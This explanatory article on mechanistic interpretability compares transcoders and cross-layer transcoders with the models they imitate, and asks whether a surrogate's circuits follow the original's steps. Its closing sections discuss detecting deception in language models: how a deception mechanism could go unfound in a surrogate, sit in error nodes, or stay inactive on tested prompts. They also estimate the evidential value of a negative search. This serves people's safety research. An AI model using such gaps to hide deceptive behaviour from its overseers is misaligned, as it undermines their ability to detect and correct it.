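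One transcoder had as many features as the layer had neurons, and as many active ones, so it could have copied the layer exactly. Its normalised error was only 0.01, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest vector in the transcoder was 0.71. For a sparse autoencoder, the similarity was 0.47. So even an error of 1% leaves room for noticeably different parts. Rarely active neurons may account for some of the difference, since they count fully in the average similarity but contribute little to the error.

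*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found the same with ordinary, non-sparse student layers trained to imitate a 10,240-neuron MLP layer from Gemma 3 4B. A student of the same size missed only 2.3% of the variation in the outputs, but just 73% of the original's neurons had a close match in it. A student one eighth the size missed 15% of the variation and matched fewer than 1% of the original's neurons.

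The sparse model could also help test whether a CLT skips steps. So far the comparison covers single layers, where there are no steps to skip. But the neurons are known in all five layers, so researchers could train a CLT on the whole model and check whether it leaves out neurons that pass information from one layer to another. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons are enough to give "eat" 95% of its usual probability. Findings about skipped steps might not apply to large models, which need more abstract concepts than a model of children's stories does.

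### Does the mechanism matter if the predictions are right?

Readers of an online version of the Boolean experiment disagreed about how much its result matters. One cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for an input on which the CLT fails.

It is easy to find inputs for which a simple lookup table and the original model give different outputs. Suppose the table has four features, ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3), one for each choice of signs. Their sum equals i on all 16 inputs. But if a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, then e is 2 and i is 1 in the original, while the lookup table gives 0.

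One of the experiment's authors replied that correct predictions are not enough. Repeated addition and the method taught in schools give the same product for any two whole numbers, but compute it differently. When another reader asked whether it matters that a CLT uses one step for a task that one layer can do, the author answered that a CLT is meant to show people how the original model solved the task.

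The two views call for different tests. Researchers can test a surrogate's predictions by running it on inputs unlike its training data, as Friedman and colleagues did with simplified transformers. To test whether it follows the same steps as the original, they can change something inside the original and check whether the change has the effect the surrogate implies.

Anthropic researchers tested a surrogate's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku by intervening on the original model. They used a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph from the surrogate, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), showed a feature for Texas leading to the answer "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California inside the original model, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat this kind of test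 as the best standard available, because the answer comes from the original model and a misleading surrogate would tend to predict effects that do not appear. They add that the features still belong to the transcoder, so the test reduces the risk of being misled without removing it.

The two views differ less if interventions count as new inputs. Someone who wants to edit or steer a model needs to predict what happens when its internal values change, and the Boolean CLT gets this wrong when e to h are swapped. The two ways of multiplying would also give different results if someone interrupted them halfway. The only remaining disagreement is about mechanisms that no feasible intervention can distinguish, and it is hard to see what practical difference the right answer would make there.

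### What a missing mechanism can show about safety

The steps of the computation matter most where nobody can test the predictions. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model would deceive people in situations too rare or too dangerous to try out, and may examine the model's mechanism to find out.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a model may contain a circuit for deception even if researchers find none in its surrogate. On a smaller scale, the Boolean CLT has no path from "a XOR b" to the answer, although the original model depends on one. In a language model, the missing mechanism could also be hidden in an error node or be inactive on every prompt the researchers tried.

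Failing to find a mechanism is still some evidence that it is absent, and that evidence is stronger when the search is more likely to find mechanisms that exist. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful mechanism, and that the search raises a false alarm in 5% of models without it. If the search finds 60% of real cases, a negative result lowers the chance from 10% to about 4.5%. If it finds 95%, the chance falls to about 0.6%. For CLTs and deception, nobody knows this detection rate. Researchers could estimate it by training models to have a known harmful mechanism and counting how often searching the surrogate finds it, though a deliberately trained mechanism may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

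A mechanism that appears in the surrogate is easier to check, because researchers can intervene on the matching part of the original, as they did with Texas. Barez and colleagues suggest doing these checks systematically with interchange interventions. In both models, researchers copy an internal value from one input's run into another's, as in the swap of e to h, and compare the results. These interventions could also serve as a training objective that penalises a surrogate for skipping a step the original uses. But someone has to choose which values to swap, and if a step is missing from the surrogate, there is no feature to start from.
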